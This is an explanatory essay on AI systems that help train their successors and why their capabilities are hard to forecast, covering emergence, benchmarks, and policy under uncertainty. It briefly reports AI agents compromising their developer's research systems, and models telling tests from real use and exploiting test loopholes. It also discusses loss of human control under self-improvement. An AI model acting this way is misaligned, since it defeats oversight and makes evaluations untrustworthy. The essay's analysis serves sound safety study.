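# AI systems that train themselves and the problem of forecasting their capabilities

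## Training, capabilities and the worry about AI that trains itself

A general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, gets its abilities from training. A training program gradually adjusts billions of numbers inside the model so that its outputs score better on some measure. The developer chooses the data, the measure and the amount of computing power, but no engineer writes the abilities in, so the developer has to find out afterwards what the model can do. Forecasting its abilities works for some quantities but not others. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to guide, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider anything from a plateau to a dramatic acceleration in AI capabilities plausible by 2030. They give AI that speeds up AI research as an example of what could cause an acceleration.

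Developers already use their current models to write code and run experiments for the next ones, and several companies aim to hand over much more of this work. This makes capabilities harder to forecast, because the rate of progress starts to depend partly on systems whose own abilities are hard to predict.

### How a model is made, and when anyone learns what it can do

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model processes a huge body of text and code and predicts, at each point, the next piece. The training program compares each prediction with what actually followed and adjusts the model's numbers slightly to reduce the error. The average error is called the pretraining loss. Engineers watch it throughout the run, and it falls smoothly as models grow, which makes it comparatively easy to forecast. But most people want to know what a model can do, and the loss is a poor guide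 to that. It may barely change while a rare skill, such as finding a security flaw in a web browser, goes from absent to useful. To detect such a skill, staff have to test saved copies of the model for it, and they can only test for skills they have thought of.

In post-training the developer turns this text predictor into an assistant, or into an agent, which is a model that acts through tools, for instance by running code. The developer gives the model examples of good answers and also uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts mathematics problems or programming tasks, a grader or an automatic check rewards the successes, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in capability increasingly come from techniques applied after pretraining, such as letting a model use more computing power on intermediate steps before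 it answers. This makes forecasting harder, because the smooth curve applies to pretraining and a growing share of the ability comes later.

Testing overlaps with post-training and intensifies before release, but it is not always conclusive. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. According to Bengio and colleagues, tests have also become less reliable because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

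By the time a model is released, the company's own staff may have been working with it for some time. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, includes a chart of engineers' output that marks both when Claude Mythos Preview became available internally and when it was released. Internal use matters because a model can begin work on its successor before any outsider has tried it.

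Companies also discover what a model can do during training. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that on 7 August 2026, while reinforcement-learning experiments on its Astra model were running, the company had preliminary evidence that Astra might have "critical" cyber capabilities, a level OpenAI had defined in advance in its safety rules. The company moved all work with the model into higher-security research environments. In the following week, the computing power allocated to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%, though researchers shifted most of the freed capacity to other models.

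Developers also keep learning what a model can do after its release, because users bring problems and tools that they never tried. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, an effort to search for weaknesses in important software, found more than ten thousand high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in its first weeks with Mythos Preview. A laboratory test can suggest that a model is good at finding such flaws, but it took actual use to show how many there were and how quickly the model would find them.

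### Capability, propensity and the score on a test

A model's capability at a task is what it can do when people prompt it well, give it suitable tools and train it to do its best. Its propensity is what it tends to do under ordinary instructions. A model that could write a working computer virus but reliably refuses has the capability without the propensity. Both can also appear together without warning. In July 2026 OpenAI temporarily shut down part of its training infrastructure after discovering that its own agents had compromised its research systems, which showed that the agents had the capability to do this and, in those conditions, the propensity.

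A capability forecast therefore gives a safety team only part of the information it needs. A model cannot carry out an attack that is beyond its capabilities, however likely it is to try, which is one reason developers tie many of their safeguards to capability.

A benchmark score is different from both of these quantities. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them. SWE-bench, for example, gives a model the code of a real software project and a bug report, and counts how often the model's fix passes the project's own tests. The score depends on the bugs, the prompt, the tools and the amount of computing power allowed. The same model may do much better with a better set-up, and the difference is called the elicitation gap. A score can also overstate a model's ability if the model finds a loophole in the marking and passes without doing the task.

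Benchmarks also have upper limits on what they can measure. Anthropic notes that scores on many benchmarks level off below 100% because some questions are ambiguous or have incorrect reference answers. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, put Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours. METR said this was near the limit of what its tasks could measure, so it could not use them to determine how far above 16 hours the model's real capability lay.

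A high score on hard tasks also doesn't guarantee success on easy ones. Bengio and colleagues describe capabilities as "jagged" because leading systems in early 2026 answered expert-level science questions but still had trouble counting the objects in a picture. A person who can answer such questions can almost always count the objects, and much of our intuition about what a good test result implies comes from experience with people.

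### The worry, and how near the companies say they are

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told the Guardian in December 2025 that by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027, people would have to decide whether to let AI systems train themselves, which Kaplan described as the "ultimate risk". In *Anthropic's Chief Scientist Says We're Rapidly Approaching the Moment That Could Doom*, an article about the interview in Futurism, Landymore quotes Kaplan on where the process leads: "You don't know where you end up." Kaplan was hopeful about keeping AI in line with human interests up to that point, but feared that once no person is involved, people might lose control of the systems or no longer know what the AI is doing.

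The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Kaplan stressed that nobody can say in advance what such a process would produce. This is a more modest claim than a prediction of disaster, and he allowed that the outcome might be very good, with large advances in science and medicine. Anthropic's later essay describes one way it could go badly. Present models misbehave on rare occasions, and if models build their successors, those faults could become more frequent and less well understood with each generation.

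Landymore was unconvinced, arguing that warnings of doom can serve as advertising because they presuppose an enormously powerful product, and that some of the field's founders, including Yann LeCun, doubt that language models can grow into the systems Kaplan has in mind. Landymore also doubted that AI was making workers more productive. That last objection now looks weakest, at least inside the AI companies, since by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's codebase. Such figures are weaker evidence against LeCun's objection, which is about how far the present method can go. Kaplan conceded that progress might stall but thought it unlikely.

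Nine months after the interview, the companies were describing self-improvement as close. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), an Associated Press story of 19 September that ran on ABC News, reported their positions. Anthropic said Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development. "Leading" meant that Claude could complete most of a given task from a high-level instruction, under human supervision. OpenAI had announced an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

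Elon Musk made the boldest forecast. In March he said that xAI, his AI company, might fully automate the improvement of its Grok models by the end of 2026 and would do so no later than 2027, according to the longer copy of the same story, KSEV Radio's *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark more cautiously gave odds of at least 60% that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported.

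People outside the companies disagreed about how to interpret these facts. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told the Associated Press that the work was getting closer to full autonomy and called pursuing it perhaps the worst idea in human history. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, pointed out that researchers had for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next, and that earlier attempts to have models improve other models had produced small gains and no great creative leaps. Experts were similarly split at a July 2025 workshop summarised in *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Some participants saw AI research by AI as a mundane extension of existing software tools. The report nonetheless concludes that it is a potential source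 of "major strategic surprise" and that preparation should start now.

Part of the disagreement is about what "recursive self-improvement" means. Some companies use the term for any contribution by AI to AI development, while others reserve it for a fully autonomous process. By the looser definition, it began years ago, but no company has announced the fully autonomous kind, and OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it did not yet know how to achieve this safely.

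### Three degrees of self-training

In the mildest form of self-training, a model learns from its own outputs. Suppose a model solves a type of problem once in fifty tries. A program can collect many attempts, keep those that pass a check and train the model on them, after which it succeeds more often. The improvement depends on the check, because without a way to tell good attempts from bad ones, training would reinforce the model's mistakes. In a related technique, distillation, a smaller model is trained on a large model's outputs. The smaller model largely matches the larger one, which is useful and inexpensive but differs from the leaps Kaplan had in mind. People still write the training program, choose the problems and decide when to stop.

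A larger step is to have AI agents do the research under human direction. The agents then change the training program and the experiments, so they influence far more than the data. Epoch AI, a research group, has divided the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. OpenAI used the same scheme to sort its own agents' output. The scheme covers deciding what to work on, designing, building and running experiments, and analysing and communicating the results. The agents' work grew in every category between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a very small part of it. People set the priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to enlarge, pause or release a system.

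Human direction can become quite limited without disappearing. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety and designed every experiment, but researchers had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Musk's remark that each Grok model "is built by the one before it" also belongs at this level, since he added that the process was not yet fully automated.

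In a closed loop, a model designs and trains its successor without human involvement, and the successor does the same in turn. This is recursive self-improvement in the strict sense, and it is the step that Kaplan's decision concerns. Anthropic dates it "20XX?" in a timeline of its own development and says that it is not inevitable. According to the company, Claude mainly lacked the necessary judgement. It could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but remained well behind them at choosing goals.

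People could still watch a closed loop, and Anthropic expects that they would move into oversight and checking. The speed of the loop could still be limited, because each round of training would need chips and electricity. Whether the loop can close and whether progress would then keep accelerating are separate questions.

### Four kinds of surprise

"Unpredictable" covers several different failures of foresight, and evidence about one of them is often poor evidence about another.

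Forecasters can correctly predict that AI systems will gain an ability and still be wrong about when. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce the results of published research from the original code and data. AI systems scored roughly 20% on it in 2024 and had nearly solved it fifteen months later, which could have been years earlier than a forecaster in 2024 expected.

Forecasters can be wrong about which ability arrives as well as when, and better predictions of timing do not fix the first mistake. It is easy to make because current models are jagged, meaning that they can do some tasks people find hard but fail at some that people find easy. Anyone who expects models to master tasks in order of human difficulty will prepare for the wrong ability. A safety team that makes this mistake will have no test ready for the ability that does arrive, because nobody thought to write one.

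Evaluators can also miss an ability that a model already has. A model that fails a test when given little computing power may pass, without further training, when it has more room to work through intermediate steps. In that case the forecast may have been right and the measurement wrong, and better prompts, better tools and more computing power would have helped. From outside, an ability that earlier tests missed can look like one that arrived sooner than forecast. When a company finds an alarming skill in a new model, it has to test the older models properly to learn whether the skill is new or was already in a product that people were using.

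Forecasters can also misjudge the pace of the whole field. According to Anthropic, the length of the tasks that models can complete on their own used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four. Over two years, the slower rate multiplies the length by about eleven and the faster rate by 64. An error about pace shifts the expected date of every ability at once, and testing today's model more carefully does not correct it. Self-training bears most directly on this kind of error, because a model that speeds up research changes the rate that forecasters are trying to extrapolate.

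## Why unpredictability is counted as a risk of its own

A wrong forecast does no damage by itself. It becomes dangerous when people have relied on it to decide which safeguards to build and how soon. The argument that unpredictability is a risk has five premises:

1. Some capabilities are dangerous unless safeguards are ready when they arrive.
2. Safeguards take time to build, and developers size them to the capabilities they expect.
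3. Developers cannot reliably foresee which capabilities will arrive, or when.
4. Late discovery is costly, because by then the company may be using the model internally or may have released it, or thieves may have copied it.
5. Self-training shortens the warning time and removes people who might have noticed.

If all five premises are true, poor foresight makes serious harm more likely, and handing AI development over to AI makes it more likely still. The argument does not require a hostile model. The first four premises also apply when people do all the research, so someone who doubts that AI will soon train itself can still accept most of the argument.

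### Smooth averages, abrupt abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) gave the first full statement of the problem. A scaling law, a formula fitted to earlier training runs, predicts a model's loss from its size, the amount of data and the computing power. Performance on any one task can still change abruptly, because that task is a tiny slice of everything the model learns. The paper compared this to the weather, where a single day is harder to forecast than the average for a season.

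Their clearest example was arithmetic in GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained in several sizes. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. A developer who had stopped at 6 billion would have had no sign of this improvement, and one who had stopped at 13 billion would have had only a weak one. The researchers said that, in their anecdotal experience, abrupt jumps occurred in a minority of tasks but were "not especially rare".

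Ganguli and colleagues also described surprises that don't involve jumps. People can type anything into a language model, so a skill may stay unknown until somebody tries the input that brings it out. To demonstrate this, they asked models to predict whether criminal defendants in Florida would reoffend, a use they oppose. Their largest model was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% of COMPAS, a risk score designed for the purpose. When the prompt mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending for Black defendants at 2.21 times the rate for white defendants, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. This example is more worrying than addition, because the ability can do harm and nobody had built the model to have it.

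Predictable loss also gives companies a reason to keep building, because they can estimate how much general improvement a given budget will buy. This makes a large training run a safer investment than most research. Companies cannot tell from the same estimate which abilities a model will gain, so the investment that predictable loss encourages also brings unexpected abilities sooner. The jumps that Ganguli and colleagues reported all came from making models larger, so they are weaker evidence about the abilities that developers now add through reinforcement learning.

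### What would make the premises true

The harm an attacker could do with a model such as Claude Mythos Preview depends on how many security flaws engineers have already repaired. Repairs take time to write, and hospitals and power companies take longer to install them. Developers tie their strongest safeguards to thresholds they set in advance, so a capability nobody listed may trigger no response.

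Suppose a safeguard takes L months to prepare, and its builders get W months of warning before a model with the dangerous capability is in use. If L is larger than W, people are exposed for L − W months. Otherwise the safeguard is ready in time. A bad forecast matters because it reduces W, but it does no harm if the safeguard can still be built in time. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make a similar point about the gap between what AI can do and what institutions can control. The gap may widen without control becoming inadequate, because existing safeguards may have a margin to spare.

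The premise about foresight is true if dangerous capabilities regularly arrive earlier than forecast by a larger margin than the safeguards allow for, or if some arrive that nobody forecast. It would be false if the errors were small compared with L, or if forecasters nearly always erred by expecting danger too soon. Accurate predictions of pretraining loss do not refute the premise, because it concerns dangerous capabilities. A few striking surprises do not establish it either, because one would also have to count the correct forecasts.

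The harm from discovering a capability late depends on what the company can still undo. It can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one whose parameters have been published or stolen. OpenAI got its evidence about Astra during training, when it could still move the model to a more secure environment. Internal use is an intermediate case, because the company still holds the model but other systems may already rely on code the model wrote.

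The premise about self-training combines two claims. The first is that warning time shrinks, which would happen if each generation of models followed the last more quickly. But AI could also speed up work on safeguards, so exposure grows only if warning time falls faster than the time needed to prepare safeguards. The second claim is that fewer people would be able to notice unexpected behaviour. An engineer who reads experimental results may spot behaviour that no test was designed to detect. If agents run the experiments and read the results, that opportunity is lost unless automated monitoring is as good at catching the unexpected.

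Keeping a person in charge of approvals may not solve this. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by the computer scientist Conitzer, compares that person to a judge deciding bail after an opaque AI system has labelled the defendant "high-risk". Conitzer doubts that the judge would go against the label. Resisting a superhuman system's arguments about an even more capable successor would be harder still. Scribner's Axios explainer, *What "RSI" means and why some fear it* (2026), also places the danger in the loss of human control, not in AI reaching the point where it can improve itself.

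### Whether it is a separate risk or a multiplier

One objection to counting unpredictability as a separate risk is that unpredictability itself harms no one. People are harmed when someone misuses a model, or when a misaligned model (one that acts against its developer's or user's intentions) does damage. Poor foresight may make both more likely, but on this view, listing it as a third risk counts the same harm twice.

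Suppose two models are equally able to break into hospital computer systems, and the attackers and hospitals are the same in both cases. Hospitals and their suppliers need nine months to fix the weaknesses. The first model's developer forecasts the ability a year before release and warns them, so they finish with three months to spare. The second model's developer discovers the ability two months after release. If that model stays available, patients are exposed for those two months and for the nine months of repairs, because the developer did not foresee the ability.

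The comparison shows that poor foresight can cause harm that good foresight would have prevented, but the objection is right that this does not make it a new kind of harm. An estimate of the risk of cyberattack should already allow for late discovery, so adding more for "unpredictability" would inflate the total. Unpredictability can still deserve separate attention as a cause of harm. A river that floods without warning kills more people than one that rises just as high after a day's notice, so it is worth paying for flood forecasts as well as flood walls. Likewise, teaching a model to refuse harmful requests would reduce misuse, but it would not help hospitals work out what to repair.

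The forecast is useful only if somebody acts on it. If the first developer had kept quiet, or if no repair were possible, the two cases would have ended in much the same way. Unpredictability can also cause harm without any misuse or misalignment, because a developer who wrongly expects a dangerous ability may needlessly delay or restrict a useful model.

### Surprises that do no harm

Most unexpected abilities, such as three-digit addition, are harmless, and many are welcome. Ganguli and colleagues were surprised to find that as language models grew, they became usable as simple recommendation systems with very little effort or training data. Someone who knew about AI only from its surprises might reasonably look forward to more of them.

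Unpredictability is a risk even if only some surprises are dangerous, because discovering a dangerous ability late does more harm than discovering a useful one late. A company that discovers a useful ability six months late loses six months of benefit and can then start using it at once, but if the ability is dangerous, other people may have been using it throughout those months. Some abilities are both useful and dangerous, since a model that finds flaws for people who repair software can also find them for attackers.

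The objection is a good argument against treating every surprise as dangerous. If one surprise in a thousand were dangerous, a rule that halted work at every surprise would halt it unnecessarily 999 times in a thousand. It makes more sense to focus on abilities that could do severe harm and whose safeguards take a long time to build. However, this approach doesn't cover dangerous abilities that nobody anticipated.

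### Whether slow adoption gives time to adapt

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more far-reaching objection in 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI methods may improve suddenly but deny that the effects on society will be sudden, because companies first have to build products and organisations have to change how they work. Electric generators had little effect on productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station. Factories gained much from them only once their owners had redesigned the buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

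Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's risks, like its benefits, come far more from deploying it than from developing it. If so, discovering a capability late in the laboratory does little harm, because society has years to respond. They also expect automation to take over AI research gradually, with no single moment when recursive self-improvement begins, which would preserve some warning time.

Narayanan and Kapoor use the failure of a hospital tool to explain why people adopt AI slowly where mistakes are serious. The tool, made by the company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The hospitals already had the tool when this weakness was discovered, which suggests that slow adoption gives only partial protection.

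A larger difficulty is that attackers can skip most of the steps that slow everyone else down. Kapoor and Narayanan say so themselves in a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* Their argument about misuse depends on whether a capability helps defenders more than attackers, and on society's resilience, or its ability to withstand harm and recover. They point out that automated tools have for years found software flaws on a scale no person could match. The tools were free to everyone, and defenders gained a great deal because they had better access to the systems they were testing.

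In the later essay, Kapoor and Narayanan respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts that AI will change the labour market slowly but argues that its risks are unusual because they emerge without even the developers knowing. He thinks this justifies extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that restricting access would gain a few months at most, because freely downloadable models are only a few months behind the best ones. Better defences, they argue, would help regardless of which capability emerged or who developed it.

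This is a good reason to rely less on forecasts, but lead time is still a problem because resilience also takes time to build. Kapoor and Narayanan say that many schools, hospitals and power grids are under-defended, and that the American government has done little about it. Slow adoption also offers little protection inside the AI companies, which already rely heavily on their own models. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict speed limits apply to its development. The objection is therefore strongest for jobs and economic growth, and weakest for cyberattacks and for a company's use of its own models.

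### What a system can do and what it will do

Even someone who knew a model's capabilities perfectly might be unable to predict its actions. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this Vingean uncertainty, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. When Vinge proposed a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, an editor replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

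*Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have predicted its moves. They could still predict that it would try to win and would probably succeed. As a player gets stronger, an observer becomes less sure of the next move and more sure of the result.

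A thought experiment in the same entry separates this unpredictability from ordinary randomness. Suppose an observer assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those same probabilities. The observer has the same expectations about each program's next move but different expectations about how the game will end. If Deep Blue makes a move that seemed unlikely, its opponent should worry, because the move probably has a strength that the observer missed, but the same move from RandomBlue is no reason to worry.

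Better tests would improve forecasts of capability but would not remove Vingean uncertainty. A perfect test could show that a system designs better training methods than any person, but people still couldn't say which methods it would design. In the chess example, confidence about the result depends on knowing Deep Blue's goal, which its programmers wrote themselves. A developer who trains a model by rewarding it knows what earned the reward, but can't be sure from that what the model will pursue in new circumstances.

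*Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) connects ignorance of what a system will do with ignorance of what it can do. A novice cannot imagine everything that a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it will not reach out and knock the board over. The program's moves are unpredictable, but the limits of its abilities restrict the surprises. Self-training would threaten this protection because those limits would keep changing.

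Narayanan and Kapoor think the problem is limited to a few fields. They agree that in chess a person can hardly do better than defer to the machine. For most real tasks, they expect people working with AI tools to keep up, and they predict that AI will not greatly outperform trained teams at forecasting events such as elections. If they are right, people will usually be able to follow what an AI system is doing, and the uncertainty about capabilities will matter more.

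### Deciding before the evidence is in

Governments have to make rules under the same uncertainty. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls their position an "evidence dilemma" and attributes it to the pace and unpredictability of AI advances. If governments act early, on limited evidence, their measures may be ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait, a sudden leap in capabilities could leave society unprepared or even make it impossible to reduce the risk. The 2026 edition adds that the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major laws usually take years. It also notes that developers hold much of the relevant evidence and often keep it private.

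Some measures ease the dilemma by making action conditional. A developer can commit now to stronger safeguards that take effect only when a test shows a certain ability, or a government can require evidence of safety before release. Less is then wasted on preparing for something that never happens. Such rules still depend on a test that detects the ability in time, so they are least effective for abilities nobody expected.

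*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) argues against waiting for conclusive evidence where the possible harm is severe, but it also warns that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to backfire. It proposes preparing now for some risks and deferring others until more is known about the capabilities behind them. Deferral is reasonable only if the evidence will come before the danger. For this, the paper relies on the claim that AI progress does not usually involve large jumps as long as computing power and other inputs grow steadily, although the overall pace may accelerate. If jumps are more common than the paper assumes, or if acceleration leaves too little time between evidence and danger, people will be unprepared for the deferred risks.

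Narayanan and Kapoor treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. But the astronomers knew the date of the possible impact, and so knew they had years to take measurements, whereas nobody knows when a dangerous AI capability might appear.

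### Disagreement about where self-improvement leads

People who try to set conditions for recursive self-improvement also disagree about what they are preparing for. In October 2026, at an event run by the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which starting the process would make sense. The proposals ranged from repairing weaknesses in computer security to ensuring that the resulting AI would not take over much of the universe with space probes. Conitzer concluded that the participants had different outcomes in mind, on three levels.

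At the first level, AI is a much stronger version of what exists now. It breaks into computer systems and proves theorems far more easily but stays largely within the digital world. At the second, it acts directly in the physical world, perhaps running robot factories and building new ones, but still reasons in terms that people can follow. At the third, people cannot understand its concepts. Even if it consulted them about its decisions, they could not give useful advice, just as a dog could not advise its owner on whether to move to Japan or Turkey.

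The right preparation depends on the level. Better computer security would help a great deal at the first level and probably very little at the third. Conitzer knows of no framework for judging which level to expect, and thinks we need one before starting. This is a deeper kind of ignorance than misjudging a date or a test score, because a forecaster who is unsure when a system will pass a benchmark still knows what passing it would mean.

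Conitzer also uses a simple model of how two companies or countries would choose whether to start. A party that starts gains 1 and causes expected damage r to each of them. If the damage from two processes adds up, each party gets 1 − 2r when both start. When only one starts, it gets 1 − r and the other gets −r. When neither starts, both get 0. Starting changes a party's result by 1 − r whatever the other does, so a self-interested party starts whenever r is below 1. If r is below 1/2, both end up better off than if neither had started. If r is between 1/2 and 1, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each does what is best for itself and both end up worse off.

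The damage might not add up. Perhaps every such process ends in disaster or none does, so that a second one adds no danger. Each party then gets 1 − r if either or both start, except that a party that holds back while the other goes ahead gets −r. Conitzer's formulas give these results:

| Expected damage r | If the damage adds up | If it does not add up |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Both start and each gains 1/2 | Both start and each gains 3/4 |
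| 3/4 | Both start and each loses 1/2 | Both start and each gains 1/4 |
| 3/2 | Neither starts | Either neither starts, or both start and each loses 1/2 |

Conitzer illustrates the bottom right-hand case with two tenants of a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if they lived alone. But if one is lighting them anyway, the other may as well enjoy candles too, because doing so won't change whether the house burns down. Conitzer suggests that people might end up in this situation by habit, if they had safely lit tiny candles for years and then only large ones were available. AI companies are similarly used to everyone pushing ahead.

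The model leaves out a great deal, including any difference in how much each party stands to gain or lose, but it shows why ignorance about r matters for agreements. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each party gains by breaking a promise to hold back, so an agreement needs penalties. In the flammable house, neither party gains by lighting the first candle, so it may be enough that each can check that the other has not lit one. Companies that cannot estimate r, or tell whether the damage would add up, do not know which kind of agreement they need.

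## Abilities that appear suddenly or without being aimed for

Researchers often call an unexpected ability "emergent". Some mean that it appears suddenly, so that models lack it over a wide range of sizes, or for most of a training run, and then have it. Others mean that the developer never set out to produce it. An ability can fit one of these meanings without fitting the other. A company that trains a model on programming problems wants it to program, but the skill could still appear suddenly. An unplanned ability might improve so gradually that anyone testing for it could have followed its progress for years.

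A safety team has to search more widely to catch unplanned abilities, but to catch sudden ones it has to measure more often, or measure something that changes before the ability does. Most of the academic dispute has been about suddenness, particularly whether the jumps are real or result from how researchers score the tests.

### The 2022 definition

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They added that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' performance. Most later work starts from this definition, which covers abilities that appear suddenly, whether or not developers aimed for them.

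One of their graphs plots scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, against the computing power used in training. Each question has four options, so guessing earns 25%. GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models trained with up to about 10²² arithmetic operations (roughly 10 billion parameters) did no better than guessing on average. The largest models in these three families, trained with 30 to 50 times as much computing power, scored far above chance, and Chinchilla got about two-thirds of the questions right. As with GPT-3's addition, the smaller models' scores showed no sign of the improvement.

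The graph has few points because developers trained each model family in only a handful of sizes. The largest GPT-3 model had about thirteen times as many parameters as the next largest, so a score that rose steadily between those two sizes would look the same on the graph as one that jumped. Testing more models of intermediate size would show which happened, but not whether the test fails to detect gradual progress.

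### How a scoring rule can make a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that researchers create many of these jumps by marking answers as wholly right or wholly wrong. A model writes its answer one token (a short piece of text, such as a digit or part of a word) at a time. Suppose an answer is L tokens long and each token is right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability p^L.

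For a ten-token answer, a per-token accuracy of 0.5 gives a score of about 0.1%. Raising it to 0.9 gives 35%, and 0.99 gives 90%. The accuracy on each token could improve at a perfectly steady rate as models grew, and the score would still sit near zero for a long time and then shoot up. Longer answers delay the rise:

| Chance that each token is right | Whole answer right, 10 tokens | 32 tokens | 100 tokens |
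|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 0.9 | 35% | 3% | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 72% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 97% | 90% |

Small tests can also hide a weak ability. A model that gets one answer in a thousand right will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten, so its graph will usually show no ability.

Multiple-choice exams such as MMLU can also hide gradual improvement. A model usually gets credit for a question only if it assigns the correct option a higher probability than any other option. That probability can rise for a long time without changing the score, until it exceeds that of the most likely wrong answer.

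Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea in three ways. First, they scored GPT-3's arithmetic answers by how many tokens would have to change to make each answer right, and the jump became a steady improvement. Second, they reviewed the emergent abilities others had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, and found that more than 92% of the cases used one of two harsh measures, exact match with the correct text or all-or-nothing marking of multiple-choice questions. Third, they deliberately produced apparent emergence in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough measure.

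This is strong evidence that the scoring rule caused many of the early jumps, but weaker evidence that it caused all of them, since a measure that smooths out some jumps may not smooth out others. The p^L formula also assumes that errors are independent, but they often aren't. A model that doesn't know how to carry a digit in addition will tend to get several digits of the same sum wrong together. In the extreme case, where the tokens of an answer are either all right or all wrong, a per-token accuracy of 0.9 gives a score of 90% and the scoring rule creates no jump.

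### Why the reply reassures only in part

A ten-digit code with one wrong digit does not open a lock, and a program with one wrong character may not run. Many of the harms that worry safety teams also depend on complete success. An attacker who completes most of the steps in a break-in, for example, still does not get in. For these harms, an all-or-nothing score is more realistic than one that gives partial credit, and the people at risk experience a jump even if the underlying abilities improved smoothly.

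The reply is better news for forecasters, because accuracy on each token changes early. Someone who had tracked it could in principle have seen the rise coming, and researchers have since tried to turn this into formulas for predicting scores. But long tasks magnify small errors in the forecast. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a forecaster expects the next model to get each step right 97% of the time, which would give a success rate of about 5%. If the true figure turns out to be 99%, the forecast for each step was off by only two percentage points, but the success rate is about 37%. The forecaster also needs to know which steps make up the task, and these are unknown when the ability is unplanned.

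Harm can begin before a model's test score jumps, because people can try again when the model fails. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts looks useless on a short test, yet 100 independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. A person can also supply the step that the model keeps getting wrong. A jump in the test score is therefore a poor guide to when the model becomes dangerous, and it may come too late.

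### Luck in the starting numbers

Some jumps are hard to explain by how the models were scored. Before training, the software fills a network with random numbers generated from a starting value called the seed. Two models with the same design, size and data but different seeds therefore start with different numbers. Engineers had generally hoped that this made little difference by the end of training.

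Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that for some tasks, whether a model of a given size succeeds depends almost entirely on its random seed. Models of the same size fell into two groups, one that solved the task reliably and one that failed it, with few in between. Increasing model size mainly raised the share of seeds that produced a successful model. That share can grow smoothly even though each model either succeeds or fails.

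Suppose that one random seed in five produces a model that learns a task at some size, and that four in five do at twice that size. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) of seeing the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed, and will probably report that the ability emerged between the two sizes. There is also a 4% chance that the smaller model succeeds and the larger one fails, as if the ability had been lost with scale. Training many models of each size would show that the success rate had risen. But a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run will not repeat it ten times with different seeds, so it sees the result of only one.

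A strict measure can exaggerate differences between seeds as well as between sizes, so Zhao and colleagues' result does not by itself prove that the jumps are independent of how the tests are scored. Even so, the result means that if one model fails a dangerous task, another model of the same size, trained in the same way, might pass it.

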